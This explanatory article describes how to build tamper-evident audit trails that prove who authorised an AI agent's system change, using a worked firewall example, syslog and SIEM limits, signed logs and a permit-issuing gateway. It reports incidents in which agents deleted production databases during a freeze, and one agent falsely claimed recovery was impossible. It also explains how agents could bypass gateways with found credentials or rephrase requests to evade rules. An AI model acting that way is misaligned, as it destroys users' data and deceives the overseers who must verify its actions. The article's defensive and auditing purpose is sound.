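# Tamper-evident audit trails for system changes made by AI: proving who authorised a change and why it was permitted

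## What the audit trail must prove and the tools it uses

A tamper-evident audit trail is a chronological record of actions and decisions that lets a later reader detect whether anyone has altered it. Organisations have long kept such records of what their staff and cloud services do. A newer subject for these records is the AI agent, an AI model that acts on other systems by calling tools. A tool is any function the model can invoke, such as a database query, a shell command or a change to a firewall. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools that developers created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026 for one connection standard, the Model Context Protocol. The cryptography behind audit trails is standard, but *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner,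 2026) argues that agents now take consequential, disputable actions of a kind that only human operators and cloud services used to take.

In an invented example, a company's operations agent asks to open TCP port 5432, the usual PostgreSQL port, on a production firewall to the 65,536 internal addresses in 10.20.0.0/16. Version 12 of the company's machine-readable policy for such changes allows this if a member of the network team approved the exact rule no more than 30 minutes earlier. Dana Ruiz, who is on that team, approves it at 14:02, and the change runs at 14:05. The next day the company adopts version 13, which requires two approvers. Three weeks later an auditor asks who authorised the change and why the policy permitted it.

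Nobody did anything wrong, but the auditor could still report a violation if she checks the change against the current policy, which requires two approvers, and finds only one name on file. She could just as easily miss a real violation. If Dana had approved nothing, someone could have typed her name into the log in the three weeks since.

### The auditor's questions

"Who authorised it and why was it permitted" breaks up into eight questions, and they need different evidence.

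1. What exactly did the agent ask for? "Open the database port" is too vague, since a rule for 10.20.0.0/15 would admit twice as many addresses.
2. In what state was the firewall at that moment? The same rule can be harmless or dangerous depending on the rules already there.
3. Who approved, and did the approval cover this exact rule?
4. Which version of the policy was in force at 14:05?
5. What command ran? It need not be the one the agent requested.
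6. What changed on the firewall as a result?
7. Has anyone altered the record since?
8. Is anything missing, such as a second change at 14:06 that left no entry?

The question about approval involves both authentication and authorisation, which Surapani and colleagues distinguish. Authentication establishes that the approval came from Dana. Authorisation concerns whether her approval was enough for this action, which depends on version 12 and on whether she was in the network team that afternoon. Her membership on the day of the audit is irrelevant, since she may have moved to another job by then.

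Published designs cover the earlier questions better than the last. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires each record to show who acted, under what authority, on which resources, under which policy clauses and with what outcome. Bindschaedler and colleagues go further, with eight fields that run from the proposed action through policy, approval, execution and effects to the origin of the documents, code and delegated authority involved. But they explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. Their recorder protects the events that reach it but does not guarantee that all events do.

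An incident in July 2025 left several of these questions unanswered. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, had spent nine days building an application with the AI agent of Replit, a service that writes and runs software from plain-language instructions. During a freeze on code changes, the agent deleted the production database, which held 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles by SaaStr's own count. SaaStr had given it eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent then falsely claimed that recovery was impossible, but Lemkin got the data back. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, as Fortune (2025) reported, and announced that Replit would separate development databases from production ones. The agent itself is the public source for the command that ran, "npm run db:push", in screenshots that the German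 technology site heise describes in *Artificial intelligence*. The agent also gave the motive, writing that it "panicked" because the database appeared empty. None of the three accounts cites a record from outside the agent that shows whether the database was empty before the command ran. Lemkin later told Fortune that the agent's statement that it had deleted the database was wrong and that he should have challenged it. It is unclear whether he meant that there was no deletion or only that it was not permanent.

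In a similar case, a coding agent wiped the database of PocketOS, a car-rental software firm, with one call to its infrastructure provider. The founder then published the agent's "confession", according to ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe a startup's database*. A model generates such a confession when someone asks for it. The text may well be accurate, but it isn't independent evidence because it comes from the system under investigation.

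### Agent, harness and gateway

The freeze in the Replit case existed only as an instruction. Lemkin's rule that the agent should change nothing without explicit permission stood in a file, replit.md, as a directive to the agent, and SaaStr concluded that nobody could enforce a true freeze within Replit's architecture. To see where a rule can actually bind, follow the firewall request along its path:

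$$c \xrightarrow{\text{agent}} a \xrightarrow{\text{harness}} \text{gateway} \xrightarrow{\text{if allowed}} \text{firewall}$$

Here $c$ is the text the agent has before it (instructions, earlier tool outputs) and $a$ is the tool call it proposes. The harness is the software that runs the agent, passes on its tool calls and usually writes its log. The gateway is a component outside the agent's control through which the call must pass to take effect. If the agent can also reach the firewall with an administrator's password that it found in a configuration file, it can bypass the gateway. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for such a gateway, keeps all keys and policy out of the harness.

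Gateways do two jobs that an auditor should keep apart. One component decides whether the policy permits the call, and another enforces the decision by making sure that nothing else runs:

$$v = D(a, s, g, p), \qquad \text{run } a \text{ only if } v = \text{allow}$$

Whether a change is allowed depends on the action, the state of the firewall, the approval and the policy version. Dana's single approval is enough under version 12 of the policy but not under version 13, even when everything else is the same, so the record must identify the policy version used.

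A flawless record of decisions is of little use if the firewall also accepts commands that nobody submitted for a decision. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), a preprint from the firm behind the system of that name, addresses this with a signed permit. The deciding component issues the permit for one exact action, policy version and state, and the executing component refuses any call without it. Fatmi made 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly and reports that none succeeded. The preprint also reports a "coverage" of 0.9993 in normal operation, which by its own definition would mean that about 7 in 10,000 attempts ran without a valid permit. Fatmi attributes the gap to injected faults and malformed requests, so the figure probably also counts attempts that were blocked. Both results come from the vendor's own tests on a single workstation.

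### Digests, signatures, chains and timestamps

A gateway can enforce the rule correctly at 14:05 and still leave no evidence that would convince an auditor three weeks later. Producing that evidence takes some cryptography, most of which relies on the hash function. This is a fixed calculation that turns an input of any length into a short output of fixed length, called the digest.

$$d = H(m)$$

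The same input $m$ always gives the same digest $d$. For a sound function such as SHA-256, whose digests are 32 bytes long, nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share one. Changing a single character of Dana's rule gives an unrelated result. The digests here are as invented as the firewall, and shortened:

- open TCP 5432 to 10.20.0.0/16 → 7c1e…a9 (illustrative)
- open TCP 5432 to 10.20.0.0/15 → e052…3b (illustrative)

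An extra space would also change the digest, even though the rule would mean the same thing. Everyone who computes digests therefore needs a canonical encoding, which gives the same data exactly one sequence of bytes.

A digest alone proves little, because anyone who edits a record can also compute and store a new digest. Secret keys make forgery harder. With a message authentication code (MAC), the writer and the checker share one key $k$. With a digital signature, the writer signs with a private key $sk$, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key $pk$.

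$$\text{MAC: } t = \mathrm{MAC}(k, m) \qquad \text{signature: } \sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(sk, m),\ \ \mathrm{Verify}(pk, m, \sigma)$$

A MAC is fast and is enough between two systems that trust each other, but it can't settle a dispute over who wrote a message, because anyone who holds the key to check a MAC can also create one. Suppose the company's approval service protects Dana's approval with a MAC, and the gateway holds the same key so that it can check the approval. The gateway could then have written the approval itself, and so could the auditor once the company gives her the key. If Dana instead signs the approval with a private key that only she controls, neither the gateway nor the auditor can forge it. The signature still doesn't rule out that someone stole her key or that she approved the change without reading it.

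Signatures protect records one at a time, so a log of perfectly signed entries can still lose one without any remaining signature failing. A hash chain ties the entries together by putting the digest of each record into the next:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i)$$

Here $r_i$ is the $i$-th record and the double bar means writing one string after the other. If someone changes the time of Dana's approval from 14:02 to 13:02, the digest of that record changes, and the stored digests no longer match from that point on. *aiAuthZ* builds its log this way and numbers every row. Its checking routine recomputes the chain from the start and reports the first gap in the numbering, wrong predecessor or altered row. A chain does not stop someone with enough privileges from rewriting the whole table and recomputing every digest. According to *aiAuthZ*, such a rewrite can be detected only by comparing the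 log with a copy of the latest digest stored where that person cannot reach it. Storing this copy is called anchoring. For large logs, engineers often use a tree of digests alongside or instead of the chain.

The company's own clock supplied the times 14:02 and 14:05, and whoever administers the clock can change it. A trusted timestamp brings in an outside authority, which takes a digest, adds the time $t$ and signs the pair:

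$$T = \mathrm{Sign}(sk_{\text{authority}},\ H(m) \,\|\, t)$$

This shows that the record existed by time $t$, but not how long it had existed. The 30-minute rule also needs an earliest time, because Dana could have signed her approval at 09:00 and had it timestamped at 14:03. To rule that out, the approval must also contain something nobody could have known at 09:00, such as the chain's latest digest as of 14:00.

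### Whom the record must withstand

These tools make a log tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof. They cannot stop someone from altering it, but a check will show that it was altered, provided that somebody runs the check against material the culprit did not control. The check does not restore the original. If an intruder deletes the entry for 14:05, the auditor learns that an entry is gone but may never learn what it contained. Official documents also confuse the two terms. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, asks how agents can log their actions in a "tamper-proof and verifiable manner", although only the verifiable part is achievable, and how to tie those actions back to human authorisation.

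The amount of evidence needed depends on who might spoil the record, and often that is a careless operator with nothing to hide. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a fictional bank that wants to know who approved the release of its chatbot, and notes that in many current deployments the answer is scattered across experiment trackers, build logs, configuration files and email threads. Cryptography does little to fix this. If someone approved a change with a thumbs-up in a chat channel, hashing the message afterwards will not show which rule they were applying, so the approval should be recorded in a fixed form when it is given.

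An intruder poses a different problem. Bindschaedler and colleagues define an attacker who takes over the machine at some time $t_c$ and may then edit, delete or reorder entries, or show different versions of the log to different readers. A tamper-evident log can protect only the history from before $t_c$. After a full takeover, the intruder writes the new entries, which can be false even though every digest matches.

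The agent may not need to break in to change its log, because the log is often stored where the agent can write to it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents keep their log in a simple JSON text file, which malicious add-on skills or tools can overwrite. An agent asked to free disk space could also reasonably decide to delete old logs first, with no malicious intent. Having the gateway write the log on a machine where the agent has no account prevents most of these problems.

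The remaining case, an operator with a motive to rewrite the log, is the hardest because the operator runs the gateway, the log and the clock, and usually holds the signing keys. Ordinary monitoring tools do not address this case because, as Bindschaedler and colleagues point out, they are built on the assumption that a single party both produces and reads the data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also leaves the operator in charge, since it assigns the configuration of tamper-evidence and log protection to deployers, the organisations that put an agent to work and may later have to answer for what it did. Suppose the open port led to a data theft and Dana had in fact approved nothing. The company could insert an approval, recompute the chain and sign everything again with its own keys, and every check that relies only on the company's systems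 would pass. A digest that an outsider had stored on the day of the change would expose the insertion, unless the company had written the false approval before that digest went out.

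## What syslog and SIEM systems record, and what they leave unproven

The company in the example already keeps logs, and the auditor would normally start there. Firewalls, like most network equipment, report events through the syslog protocol. *The Syslog Protocol* (Gerhards, 2009) defines the standard message format and the roles of the machines that handle messages. An originator creates a message, relays may forward it, and a collector gathers it for analysis. Many companies feed these messages into a SIEM (security information and event management) system, which makes logs from many sources searchable and raises alerts.

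When the new rule takes effect at 14:05, the firewall sends something like this invented line:

```
<109>1 2026-09-08T14:05:07.212Z fw-prod-01.example.com fwmgr 4411 RULEADD [change@32473 user="svc-netops" action="permit" proto="tcp" dport="5432" src="10.20.0.0/16"] rule 218 added
```

The number 109 encodes a category and an urgency (13, for log audit, times 8, plus 5, for notice). After the protocol version come the time, the machine's name, the program, its process number and the type of message. The square brackets hold named fields that the vendor can define, and a few words of free text close the line. Against the auditor's eight questions it does poorly:

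| Question | Evidence in the line |
|---|---|
| What did the agent ask for? | None. The rule is the one the firewall accepted, which may differ from the request |
| What was the state before? | None |
| Who approved? | None. "svc-netops" is the account that logged in |
| Which policy version applied? | None |
| What command ran? | Partial: the resulting rule, but not the command |
| What changed? | One new rule, but not its effect in combination with the others |
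| Has anyone altered the record? | None |
| Is anything missing? | None here, though an optional counter would reveal some lost lines |

The account svc-netops is a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. If three agents and a nightly backup script all log in to the firewall with it, the line doesn't show that an agent made the change, let alone for whom the agent was working. A separate account for each agent would identify the agent, but Dana's name would still be absent because she never logged in to the firewall.

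### On the way to the collector

The line could also be false, because the basic format does not authenticate its fields. The firewall fills in its own name, so Gerhards describes a sample message as coming from a host that "identifies itself as" the name given. The operator can assign any program name.

How easily someone can exploit this depends on the transport. Syslog has traditionally travelled over UDP, which sends each message as a separate packet and never checks whether it arrived. *Transmission of Syslog Messages over UDP* (Okmianski, 2009) warns that the receiver can't verify that a message came from the reported sender or detect that one was lost. In one attack it describes, someone stops a critical process and then sends a forged notice that it has restarted. In the firewall case, a person who opened a second port at 14:06 could follow the genuine log line with a forged one reporting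 that the rule had been removed. An attacker could also record a machine's normal messages, disconnect the machine and replay the messages with new timestamps.

TLS, the encryption used for web traffic, prevents most of this on any single connection. *Transport Layer Security (TLS) Transport Mapping for Syslog* (Miao, Ma and Salowey, 2009) specifies how the two ends prove their identity with certificates and detect changes to messages in transit. But TLS protects each connection separately. A relay decrypts the firewall's line, holds it as plain text and sends it on over a new connection. Whoever controls the relay can change /16 to /24, and the collector will still see a valid connection from a machine it trusts. The name in the sender's certificate need not match the name in the message, as Miao and colleagues note, and with a relay in between it usually won't. If a connection breaks, the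 sender can't always determine which messages arrived, because the receiving application doesn't acknowledge them.

Gerhards requires receivers to accept messages of only up to 480 bytes, recommends 2,048, and lets them truncate or discard messages larger than they support. The line above has about 180 bytes. A rule with several dozen address ranges would not fit into 480 bytes, nor would a long justification from the agent. Truncation always removes the end of a message, so if the agent's text came before the address range, a long justification could unintentionally cut off the most important field.

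Overload does similar damage. When a sender or relay has to drop messages, the standard recommends dropping the less severe ones first. That helps keep a network running, but it puts the record of a successful, apparently permitted change at risk, because such a change is a routine event. Our line has the severity "notice", so only informational and debugging messages would be dropped before it. Making the sender wait until the collector has taken each message could prevent this, but Gerhards cautions that it can bring a whole machine to a standstill, which is one reason operators accept some loss.

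Timestamps also depend on the sender's clock. A sender may add a field stating how accurate its clock is, and one example in the standard declares an accuracy of 60 seconds either way. If the approval service and the firewall can each be up to a minute off, an approval stamped 13:36 and a change stamped 14:05 appear 29 minutes apart but could be anywhere from 27 to 31, so nobody can tell whether the change met the 30-minute rule. An approval stamped one minute before a change may really have come after it. Dana's three minutes leave enough room, provided the declared accuracy is right, but the accuracy field is optional and its value generally comes from whoever configured the sender.

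### In the collector and the SIEM

Gerhards explicitly leaves storage out of the protocol, so what happens to the line after it arrives depends entirely on the products and people at the receiving end. A collector may append it to a text file, where an administrator of that machine can change the account name or delete the line without leaving any sign in the remaining text. The firewall can send the same message to two collectors, so that anyone altering the record would have to edit both copies. This helps a good deal if different people run the collectors, but very little if the same administrator has access to both.

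The SIEM changes the line even when everyone is honest. Its parser extracts fields, and a normalisation step maps them to a common vocabulary so that analysts can search products from different vendors together. Suppose the common vocabulary has a field for a single source address and none for a range. The stored event might then read:

- time: 14:05:07
- action: permit
- account: svc-netops
- source address: 10.20.0.0
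- port: 5432

The "/16" is gone, so the rule that Dana approved can no longer be told apart from a wider one. Small formatting errors can have similar effects. One of the invalid examples Gerhards gives has a stray space between two bracketed groups of fields, which turns the second group into free text. If the approval reference were in that second group, a search on the approval field would not find it. Many SIEM systems can keep the original line beside the normalised event, and anyone who expects an audit should insist on this, because a digest or signature computed over the original bytes will not match the normalised version.

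The event eventually expires. If this company keeps searchable logs for 90 days, the auditor can still find it, but a lawyer who searches after six months finds nothing. *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a security company, explains that an empty result is hard to interpret because the search may have failed to return the record, the available store may not contain it, or it may never have arrived. A record that arrived on time may since have expired. To conclude that the firewall never reported the change, the lawyer would need evidence of what the company had deleted and when.

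### Signed, sealed and write-once logs

Engineers have known about most of these weaknesses for a long time and have built stronger forms of logging. The one closest to ordinary syslog is the subject of Kelsey, Callas and Clemm (2010), in *Signed Syslog Messages*. A signer, which may be the firewall or a separate program, numbers the messages and periodically sends an extra message with their digests:

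$$B = \big(n,\ c,\ H(m_n),\ \dots,\ H(m_{n+c-1})\big), \qquad \sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(sk, B)$$

Here $n$ is the number of the first message in the block $B$ and $c$ is the number of messages it covers. (The real format has more fields, including a counter for restarts.) To check a stored log, the auditor verifies the signature on each block, computes the digest of every stored line and compares these digests with the ones in the blocks. The auditor then writes each matching line to an authenticated file under its message number. If an administrator has changed /16 to /24, the digest of the edited line matches nothing and its number is missing from the authenticated file. A deleted or lost line leaves the same gap, so the auditor learns which message is affected but not always what happened to it.

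Signing covers the whole path from the signer to the auditor, including relays, which is a clear advance on TLS, but it is fragile. Any relay that reformats or shortens a line makes it stop matching its signed digest, and a 480-byte signature block has room for only nine digests, which is why Kelsey and colleagues advise against UDP. Signatures arrive after the messages they cover, within 30 seconds in one sample configuration and five minutes in another, and a line has no protection until then. If someone removes the most recent lines together with their signature blocks, the store contains no later block that would reveal the gap.

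The bigger limitation is that the company controls the private key. As Kelsey and colleagues put it, "Any party that controls a private key can sign anything it pleases." Wu and colleagues add that the numbering can reveal a missing message but does not specify which steps of an action should have produced one. If the approval service never sent anything to syslog, the numbering will have no gap.

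Sealed journals deal with an intruder who takes over the machine that holds the log. The journal of systemd, the service manager on most Linux distributions, has such an option, which could protect logs on the gateway or the collector. The machine seals the entries of each interval with a MAC and then replaces its key:

$$t_j = \mathrm{MAC}(k_j, \text{entries}_j), \qquad k_{j+1} = F(k_j)$$

The function $F$ is easy to compute forwards and infeasible to reverse, and the machine erases each old key after use. An intruder who arrives at 15:00 finds only the current key and cannot recompute the seal on an entry from 14:05. With the default interval of 15 minutes, an intruder who arrives at 14:07 may still find the key that covers 14:05. The operator keeps a separate verification key away from the machine, and anyone who has it can derive the key for every interval. Whoever can check the journal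 can therefore also forge it, which is the same weakness that MACs have in disputes. If the company holds the verification key, the seals cannot show whether the company itself altered the journal.

Write-once storage prevents records from being overwritten or deleted before a set date. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on such storage sufficient for internal audits. That seems right if the threat is a careless or dishonest administrator who cannot change the storage settings. Some products let a privileged account lift the lock, so the auditor has to check which lock mode was on and who held that account. An outsider must trust the storage provider's claim that the lock was in force throughout. The lock also protects any false record that reaches the store.

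Cloud providers can go further because they control the machinery that writes the log. CloudTrail is the service with which Amazon Web Services (AWS) records calls to a customer's cloud account. If the firewall in the example were one of AWS's own, CloudTrail would log the call that opened the port. According to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*, each digest file lists the log files that CloudTrail delivered in the past hour, with their hash values, and contains the signature of the previous digest file. In simplified form, with $L_1, \dots, L_k$ as the hour's log files:

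$$D_n = \big(H(L_1), \dots, H(L_k),\ \sigma_{n-1}\big), \qquad \sigma_n = \mathrm{Sign}(sk_{\text{AWS}}, D_n)$$

AWS's *Custom implementations of CloudTrail log file integrity validation* describes how to check log files against signed digest files. A checker picks the AWS public key that matches the fingerprint in the digest file, rebuilds the string that AWS signed and verifies the signature. The checker then compares the hash of each log file with the value listed in the digest file and moves to the preceding digest file. AWS's command-line tool automates this procedure and, according to AWS, detects changed or deleted log files and digest files. The tool checks only the log files that a digest file lists, so a forged log file placed beside the real ones would not make the check fail. The auditor must confirm separately that the file she is reading is on the list.

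For the firewall dispute, this is much better evidence than signed syslog. The company stores the log files but lacks AWS's signing key, so it can't insert a false call or alter a real one unnoticed. AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* calls undetected forgery "computationally infeasible", which is fair unless the forger is AWS. AWS writes the log, computes the hashes, holds the private key and supplies the public one, so it could produce a second history that passes every check. Most auditors will accept that risk, since AWS rarely has a stake in whether Dana approved a rule, though it might if the dispute were about a fault in AWS. The protection also starts only when the log files are delivered, and it is optional. AWS's *Enabling log file integrity validation for CloudTrail* says it is on by default for new trails created in the web console, but command-line users have to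 add an option.

### An effect is not a permission

Even if all of this works perfectly, and the auditor has the exact line the firewall sent at 14:05 with proof that nobody has altered it, the line doesn't show whether anyone approved the change or whether the policy permitted it. Dana may have approved the rule at 14:02, and the gateway may have correctly applied version 12 of the policy. Or nobody approved anything, and the gateway let the request through because of a configuration error. In both cases the firewall adds the same rule for the same account at the same moment, so it sends an identical line.

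The reason is that the line depends only on the action $a$ and the firewall's state $s$, whereas the gateway's verdict also depends on the approval $g$ and the policy version $p$:

$$\text{line} = L(a, s)$$

The firewall's log line does not depend on $g$ or $p$, so neither can be recovered from it. Signing, sealing, chaining and write-once storage preserve the line after the firewall has produced it, but they cannot add information the firewall never had. The same applies to CloudTrail if it receives only the call and the account.

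Fatmi similarly argues that observability tools record effects after execution and leave no verifiable explanation of why a system allowed an action. Fatmi makes a competing product and so has an interest in that conclusion, but the two histories support it independently of the preprint. Fatmi also claims that logging systems cannot supply the missing boundary. This is true of enforcement, since a log entry can't stop a command, but it doesn't rule out using a logging system to carry evidence that another component has produced.

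An auditor would look for the missing inputs elsewhere. The ticketing system may contain a request titled "open DB port for reporting" with Dana's approval at 14:02, and the policy repository may show that version 12 was current that day. This is often enough when nobody disputes the facts. But the ticket does not include 10.20.0.0/16, the only link between the ticket and the change is that they are three minutes apart, and administrators can usually edit old tickets. The repository shows which version was current, but the gateway may have loaded a different one. A better record would have to capture these inputs when the gateway decides. Fatmi's design does this by storing the policy version and a digest of the state with each decision.

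### What SIEM systems do well

SIEM systems have these limits because their designers built them to detect incidents, not to prove who authorised a change. If port 5432 on a production firewall suddenly opens to 65,536 addresses, someone should know that afternoon. Unlike a hash chain, a SIEM can raise that alert and connect the change with an odd login ten minutes earlier or a surge of database traffic ten minutes later.

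A SIEM could also hold better records. Syslog lets any organisation with a registered number define its own fields, so the gateway could send a message with the digest of the request, an approval reference and the policy version. The SIEM would index these fields, and an analyst could list every change made under version 12 in seconds. Bindschaedler and colleagues report far better precision for structured queries than for plain text search, but a SIEM that has parsed the same fields can run structured queries too. Size limits would still apply, and a protected original would have to be kept outside the index, because the SIEM would make the record searchable without guaranteeing its integrity.

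Ordinary logs also provide a check that the gateway's richer records can't, because they come from other machines. If the gateway recorded one change that afternoon but the firewall reported two, at 14:05 and 14:06, one of them may have bypassed the gateway. Comparing the two sets of records is one of the few ways to find such actions, and it works best when the firewall sends its logs to a collector that the gateway's administrators can't edit. A company that replaced its syslog pipeline with a gateway log would lose this check.

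### Whether agent tracing closes the gap

Traces, a newer kind of log available to developers of AI agents, look more promising. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does as it handles a request, divides each trace into spans. Each span covers one operation and records its start, its end and any named attributes the developer attaches. Products such as LangSmith and Langfuse present similar records for agents. For the firewall change, a trace could contain one span for the whole task, several for the calls to the model and one for the tool call, including the port and address range.

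That would give the auditor some evidence of what the agent requested. If the gateway and the firewall's management software pass on the trace's identifier, she can connect the request to the resulting change without guessing from timestamps. A trace is probably the best record available for finding out why an agent made a mistake.

Traces have the same defects as other logs when used as proof that a change was permitted. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that the logs behind tracing tools remain editable. The harness usually produces the spans that make up a trace, so a compromised harness can fabricate them. Many deployments also keep only a sample of their traces to save money. A sample is enough for measuring response times, but it may omit the change an auditor needs to examine.

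Traces often include the model's reasoning as well, but this does not prove why the change was allowed, because a model may reason that Dana has surely approved a change when she has not. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning out of their own records, partly because its form varies between providers and versions and partly for privacy. A developer could attach an attribute such as approved_by="dana.ruiz" to the tool call, which would give the trace a field for the approver. But the harness writes that value, and it could write the same value even if Dana had not approved the change.

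## How an action and the decision about it become one fixed record

The gateway can link an approval to the rule that runs, the state of the firewall and the text of the policy by computing a digest of each and putting the digests into one record before the change runs. A label such as approved_by="dana.ruiz" does not create this link on its own. An auditor can later recompute the digests if she starts from exactly the same bytes as the gateway did.

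### One action, one sequence of bytes

These two JSON texts describe the same firewall rule:

```
{"op":"permit","proto":"tcp","port":5432,"src":"10.20.0.0/16"}
{ "src": "10.20.0.0/16", "port": 5432.0, "op": "permit", "proto": "tcp" }
```

The two versions differ in field order, spacing and the way they write the port number, so their digests don't match. If Dana's approval service hashed the first and the gateway hashed the second, the gateway would refuse a change that she had properly approved.

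Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman (2020), in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, set out a remedy. Systems exchange JSON in whatever form they like, and each converts its own copy to a canonical form before hashing. The scheme sorts the fields, writes numbers and strings the way JavaScript does and accepts only a restricted subset of JSON called I-JSON, according to pkg.go.dev's *JSON Canonicalization*, the documentation of a version for the Go programming language. Both texts above become:

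```
{"op":"permit","port":5432,"proto":"tcp","src":"10.20.0.0/16"}
```

The restriction to I-JSON closes a security hole because I-JSON forbids duplicate fields. Many JSON parsers accept duplicates, so without the restriction a request could contain one src of 10.20.0.0/16 and another of 0.0.0.0/0 (every address). The gateway might check the first while the firewall applied the second.

The main alternative is CBOR, a compact binary format with rules for deterministic encoding, specified in *Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)* (Bormann and Hoffman, 2020). Bindschaedler and colleagues use it for their recorder and claim that it eliminates JSON's problems with key order, floating-point numbers and Unicode. The claim is right for key order but overstated for floating-point numbers and Unicode.

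CBOR encodes the integer 5432 and the floating-point number 5432.0 differently, so two programs can both follow the deterministic rules and still produce different bytes for Dana's port. McNally (2025), in *dCBOR*, notes that the standard leaves some important choices to the application developer, and proposes narrower rules. A working-group draft from the IETF, the body behind most internet standards, adds clarifications and examples but makes no technical changes. JCS treats every number as a 64-bit floating-point value, which represents all whole numbers exactly only up to 9,007,199,254,740,992. A ticket number one higher would be rounded to that value, so the two tickets would share a digest. Writing long identifiers as text avoids this.

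Unicode can represent "ü" as one character or as a "u" followed by a separate accent. An address group called "Zürich" might therefore have two encodings that look identical on screen, and neither JCS nor standard CBOR merges them. Merging them is safe only if the firewall also treats the two names as the same group.

Default values are the most dangerous of these pitfalls. On some firewalls, a rule without a source address applies to every address, so leaving src out of a request makes the rule much broader. The encoder should fill in all defaults before it computes the digest, so that the approver sees "any" and the policy is checked against it. A firmware update can change the defaults, so the record should also identify the version of the encoding rules.

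### The decision record and the outcome record

The canonical bytes give the action digest. From here on, $a$ stands for this digest rather than for the tool call, and $D$ for a record rather than for the deciding function:

$$a = H(\text{canon}(\text{action}))$$

$$D = \big(a,\ H(\text{policy}),\ H(\text{pre-state}),\ H(\text{approval}),\ \text{verdict},\ \text{time}\big)$$

$$O = \big(H(D),\ \text{what ran},\ \text{result},\ H(\text{post-state}),\ \text{time}\big)$$

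The gateway writes the decision record $D$ before the change and the outcome record $O$ after it. For Dana's rule they might look like this, with invented and shortened digests:

```
DECISION RECORD
action      7c1e…a9                  permit tcp 5432 from 10.20.0.0/16
policy      b94d…17                  full text of version 12
pre-state   2f60…c4                  firewall rules before the change
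approval    d8a3…5e                  Dana Ruiz, 14:02
verdict     allow
time        2026-09-08T14:05:06.940Z

OUTCOME RECORD
decision    41b7…e0                  digest of the record above
ran         93fa…6d                  command sent to the firewall
result      rule 218 added
post-state  6ec5…08                  firewall rules after the change
time        2026-09-08T14:05:07.655Z
```

The notes on the right are only for the reader. The record contains the digests, and the originals are stored elsewhere. The command needs its own entry because the gateway has to translate the approved rule into the firewall's language, and the translation can be wrong.

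The digest $H(D)$ must cover every field, because anyone could later change an uncovered field without affecting the digest. If the time were stored outside the record, someone could change the decision time from 14:40 to 14:05 and bring an expired approval back within the 30-minute limit. They could also attach Dana's signature for a harmless rule to this one if the approval were outside, or change a refusal to a permission if the verdict were outside.

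The gateway also has to encode the record as a whole, with its field names, because joining the values alone can give two different rules the same digest. For example, port 5432 followed by 10.20.0.0/16 and port 54321 followed by 0.20.0.0/16 both give the string "543210.20.0.0/16".

Once the outcome record $O$ contains $H(D)$, the hash of the decision record $D$, anyone who alters the decision must also rewrite $O$ to match. The hash chain links both records to the rest of the log.

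### How Faramesh makes execution depend on the record

Writing $D$ first is only useful if nothing can run without it. Fatmi's system Faramesh ensures this with its signed permits, which it issues at the end of a process with five steps:

1. The system turns the agent's proposal into a structured action and discards the agent's reasoning. The fields are the actor, the target system, the operation, the resource, the parameters, the "blast radius" (how much the action could affect) and the context.
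2. It fills in defaults, replaces synonyms with standard terms, orders the fields and computes the digest.
3. It evaluates the action against the policy and a snapshot of the state. The verdict is permit, deny or defer.
4. It appends a decision record to the log.
5. If the verdict allows the action, it issues the permit, which can have an expiry time.

The executor, the component that carries out the action, checks the permit against what it is about to do. In Fatmi's tests, all 10,000 attempts to use a valid permit for a different action failed, as did all 50,000 attempts under an outdated policy version. For an ordinary firewall, which does not support such permits, the executor would be a separate program that holds the firewall's password.

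Faramesh returns the verdict "defer" when an action still needs human approval. If the agent had asked at 13:58, Faramesh would have deferred the request. Dana's approval at 14:02 would then have become part of the state, and Faramesh would have evaluated the action again rather than releasing the change on the approval alone. Faramesh therefore applies the same rules whether or not a person is involved.

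The second step goes well beyond JCS or CBOR, because Faramesh tries to give all actions with the same meaning the same digest. "Deploy payments to prod" and "release payments to production" should match, so that an agent can't evade a rule by rephrasing its request. The danger is that actions with different meanings may also get the same digest. In one of Fatmi's examples, an email whose body ends in a space gets the same digest as one whose body does not. That is harmless in an email but might not be in a file name. If the table of synonyms wrongly treated two firewalls as one, an approval to open the first would also let an agent open the second, and every digest would still match. Fatmi reports that 10,000 proposals produced a single digest, but that tests only whether variants merge when they should. Giving two different actions the same digest would be a worse error, and the preprint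 doesn't report how often that happens.

Faramesh's record is also thinner than $D$ and $O$ together:

$$r_i = \big(i,\ H(\text{action}),\ \text{policy version},\ H(\text{state}),\ \text{verdict},\ \text{time},\ H(r_{i-1})\big)$$

The policy appears as a label, such as "policies:v12" in Fatmi's sample trace. Fatmi requires that a label always refer to the same rules, but the record doesn't change if an administrator edits the file behind the label. Recording a digest of the policy text would expose the edit. The approval is part of the state and has no separate field, so an auditor needs the full state snapshot to find Dana's name.

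Faramesh deliberately records no outcomes. Fatmi acknowledges that the log proves what the system decided, but not whether other systems complied. Bindschaedler and colleagues record the execution and its effects in the same event as the approval, which tells an auditor more. But the system can't complete that event until the tool returns, so a crash before then could leave a change with no record. Keeping separate records for the decision and the outcome avoids both problems.

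### Crashes, retries and refusals

The gateway should send the command only after the log has confirmed that $D$ is stored durably, meaning that it would survive a power cut. A record that is still in memory when the machine fails is lost. With this order, the log and the firewall can end up in the following states:

| What happens | In the log | On the firewall |
|---|---|---|
| Crash before $D$ is stored | Nothing | No change |
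| Crash after $D$, before execution | $D$ only | No change |
| Crash after execution, before $O$ | $D$ only | Rule 218 added |
| Refusal | $D$ with verdict "deny" | No change |
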